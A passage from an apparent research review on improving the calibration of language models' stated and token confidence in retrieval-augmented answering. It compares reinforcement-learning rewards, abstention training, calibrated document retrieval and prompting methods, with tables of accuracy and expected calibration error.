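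| Model | Ordinary reward | Brier-based, λ = 1 | Brier-based, λ = 1/3 | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% / 0.610 | 21.2% / 0.027 | 35.8% / 0.203 | 36.6% / 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% / 0.441 | 24.4% / 0.050 | 40.5% / 0.177 | 40.9% / 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% / 0.287 | 33.1% / 0.036 | 40.1% / 0.127 | 41.8% / 0.106 |

The Brier-based reward with λ = 1 produced nearly perfect calibration but lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. An agent can be well calibrated by giving up on hard questions and stating 0% confidence, but such an agent is not very useful.

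The margin-separated reward cut ECE by up to 68%, in Qwen2.5-3B, while accuracy stayed within 2 points, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from the stated confidence. The cuts were smaller on the two datasets used in training, 23% to 59%. Xuan and colleagues also report better calibration with live web search. In a separate test on mathematics with code, the reward lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on the AIME problems from about 0.69 to between 0.52 and 0.57, which is still very poor.

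The trained agents may not have learned to give intermediate probabilities. For Qwen2.5-3B with the margin-separated reward, the ECE and the Brier score were within 0.003 of each other on all three datasets. The two scores are equal when every confidence is 0% or 100%, because each wrong answer given 100% and each right answer given 0% then adds the same amount to both. So this agent probably learned to rate its answers as either certainly right or certainly wrong.

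According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models mostly report the same few confidence values from the start of training to the end, which leaves few other values for the reward to reinforce. Fine-tuning the models beforehand to change this tendency improved calibration with five different reinforcement-learning methods, without reducing accuracy.

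*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) takes another approach, training reasoning and confidence separately. This improved calibration in models of up to 14 billion parameters while keeping accuracy competitive. Longer tasks remain a gap in this research. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration rewards applied to single answers, not to whether an agent would eventually complete a long task.

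### Learning when not to answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, combined a Brier penalty with the option of answering "I don't know". They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B five retrieved passages per question and measured token confidence *c*, the average probability of the answer's tokens. A right answer scores 1 − 0.5(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one scores −1 − 0.5*c*². At 90% confidence, these scores are 0.995 and −1.405.

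The reward for abstention depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and rises with the probability that the model would be right less than half the time. For example, the reward is 0.31 if one of four attempts was right and −0.31 if three were.

With CalibraRL, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.349 to 0.242 across both models and three datasets. ECE covers only the questions a model chose to answer. Accuracy on those questions was about 16 percentage points higher than with prompting alone, while ECE fell by 11 points. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. CalibraRL apparently narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the models better and more selective, without making them less confident.

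That still helps users. The precision and truthfulness scores that Zhang and colleagues report imply that, per 100 questions, right answers rose from 36 to 38, wrong answers fell from 33 to 17, and abstentions rose from 31 to 45. The confidence penalty contributed little, since accuracy on answered questions was only about 1 point lower without it.

The margin-separated reward had the larger effect on confidence itself. But the two methods are hard to rank because one used stated confidence and required the model to answer every question, while the other used token confidence and let it abstain.

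### Choosing documents that lead to right answers

An earlier remedy changes which documents enter the context. Search systems usually rank documents by how closely they match the question, which doesn't guarantee that they help answer it. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained a separate predictor to estimate the chance that someone who relied on a document would decide correctly. Their system, CalibRAG, retrieves 20 documents, scores each one and uses the best. If the best score is below 50%, the system can reword the query and search again. It also shows the user the score as its confidence.

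To train the predictor, the researchers had one model write advice from each document. A second model, standing in for the user, then answered the question ten times with that advice, and its share of right answers became the predictor's target. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 8B, CalibRAG reached 42.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.106. Reordering the documents with GPT-3.5 instead gave 38.5% and 0.248. The ECE comparison is a little unfair because the researchers treated ordinary relevance scores as probabilities, but this doesn't affect the gain in accuracy.

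CalibRAG computes confidence separately from the model that writes the advice, so that model's overconfidence can't directly affect the score. It has to score 20 documents for every search. Its test used a stand-in instead of people, and real users respond to length and citations in ways that the stand-in may not.

### Asking for confidence separately

Prompting remedies need no access to the model's weights. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed models ten multiple-choice science questions and asked how many they could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt. For comparison, they had the models answer ten questions and estimate their score in the same prompt, or state a confidence with each answer. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of subject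 and difficulty. (The paper's own column of averages swaps Claude's figures with GPT-4o's.)

| Model | Confidence with each answer | Answers and estimate together | Estimate in a separate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

Average accuracy was almost the same with separate prompts as with a confidence for each answer, so the improvement came from lower confidence. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of separating the prompts, because both involve an estimate for ten questions at once.

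The lower confidence made calibration worse on easy questions. In high-school biology, Llama's ECE rose from 2 points to 10 and Claude's from 2 to 11. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o went from 56 points of overconfidence to 11 points of underconfidence. An estimate for ten questions also can't show which answers are wrong.

Other experiments support asking for a model's confidence after it answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated afterwards was usually slightly better calibrated, with the largest gains in mathematics. In *LLM Microscope*, Llama 3 8B's confidence before answering trivia questions predicted its success no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Using its confidence after answering raised the share of correct predictions from 70% to 79%. The benefit Xu and colleagues found may therefore depend on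 asking about a set of ten questions at once.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose keeping the model's answer in the context but presenting it as the user's. This reduced average ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on how they measured confidence, in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The method needs one more call to the model and doesn't change the answer. But it can't remove the main cause of the miscalibration, which is the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. That training raised the ECE of token confidence by 13 points on average, while the chat format added about 3.

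Prompting remedies are also sensitive to wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that confidence prompts with the same meaning produced different scores for the same answer. The differences were large enough to change decisions that depend on a confidence threshold.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Requirements | Extra work per answer | Models tested | Tested with documents or search? |
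|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A temperature, ideally fitted on known answers | Almost none | Open, 3–7B | Yes |
| NOVA | Model weights, about 2,000 examples | Written judgments of passages | Open, 7–8B | Yes |
| Margin-separated reward | Model weights, reinforcement learning | None | Open, 3–7B | Yes |
| CalibraRL | Model weights, reinforcement learning | None | Open, 7–8B | Yes |
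| CalibRAG | Model weights, a trained predictor | Scoring 20 documents | Mainly open, 7–8B | Yes |
| Separate estimate | A prompt | One call per ten questions | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | No |
| Answer shown as the user's | A prompt | One call | Open, 4–70B | No |

Companies that train models could use any of these remedies, but people using a closed model are mostly limited to prompts. They can also have the model read each document separately, which partly repaired Qwen's forecasts but requires one call per document. They can put NOVA's rules in the prompt too, though the rules have been tested only on small models.

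Researchers could combine the two prompting remedies at the bottom of the table with retrieval. In a second conversation, they would give a current model the question, the documents and the proposed answer, attribute the answer to someone else, and ask for the probability that it is right. Testing this with both good and misleading documents would show whether it lowers confidence only where it should or everywhere.
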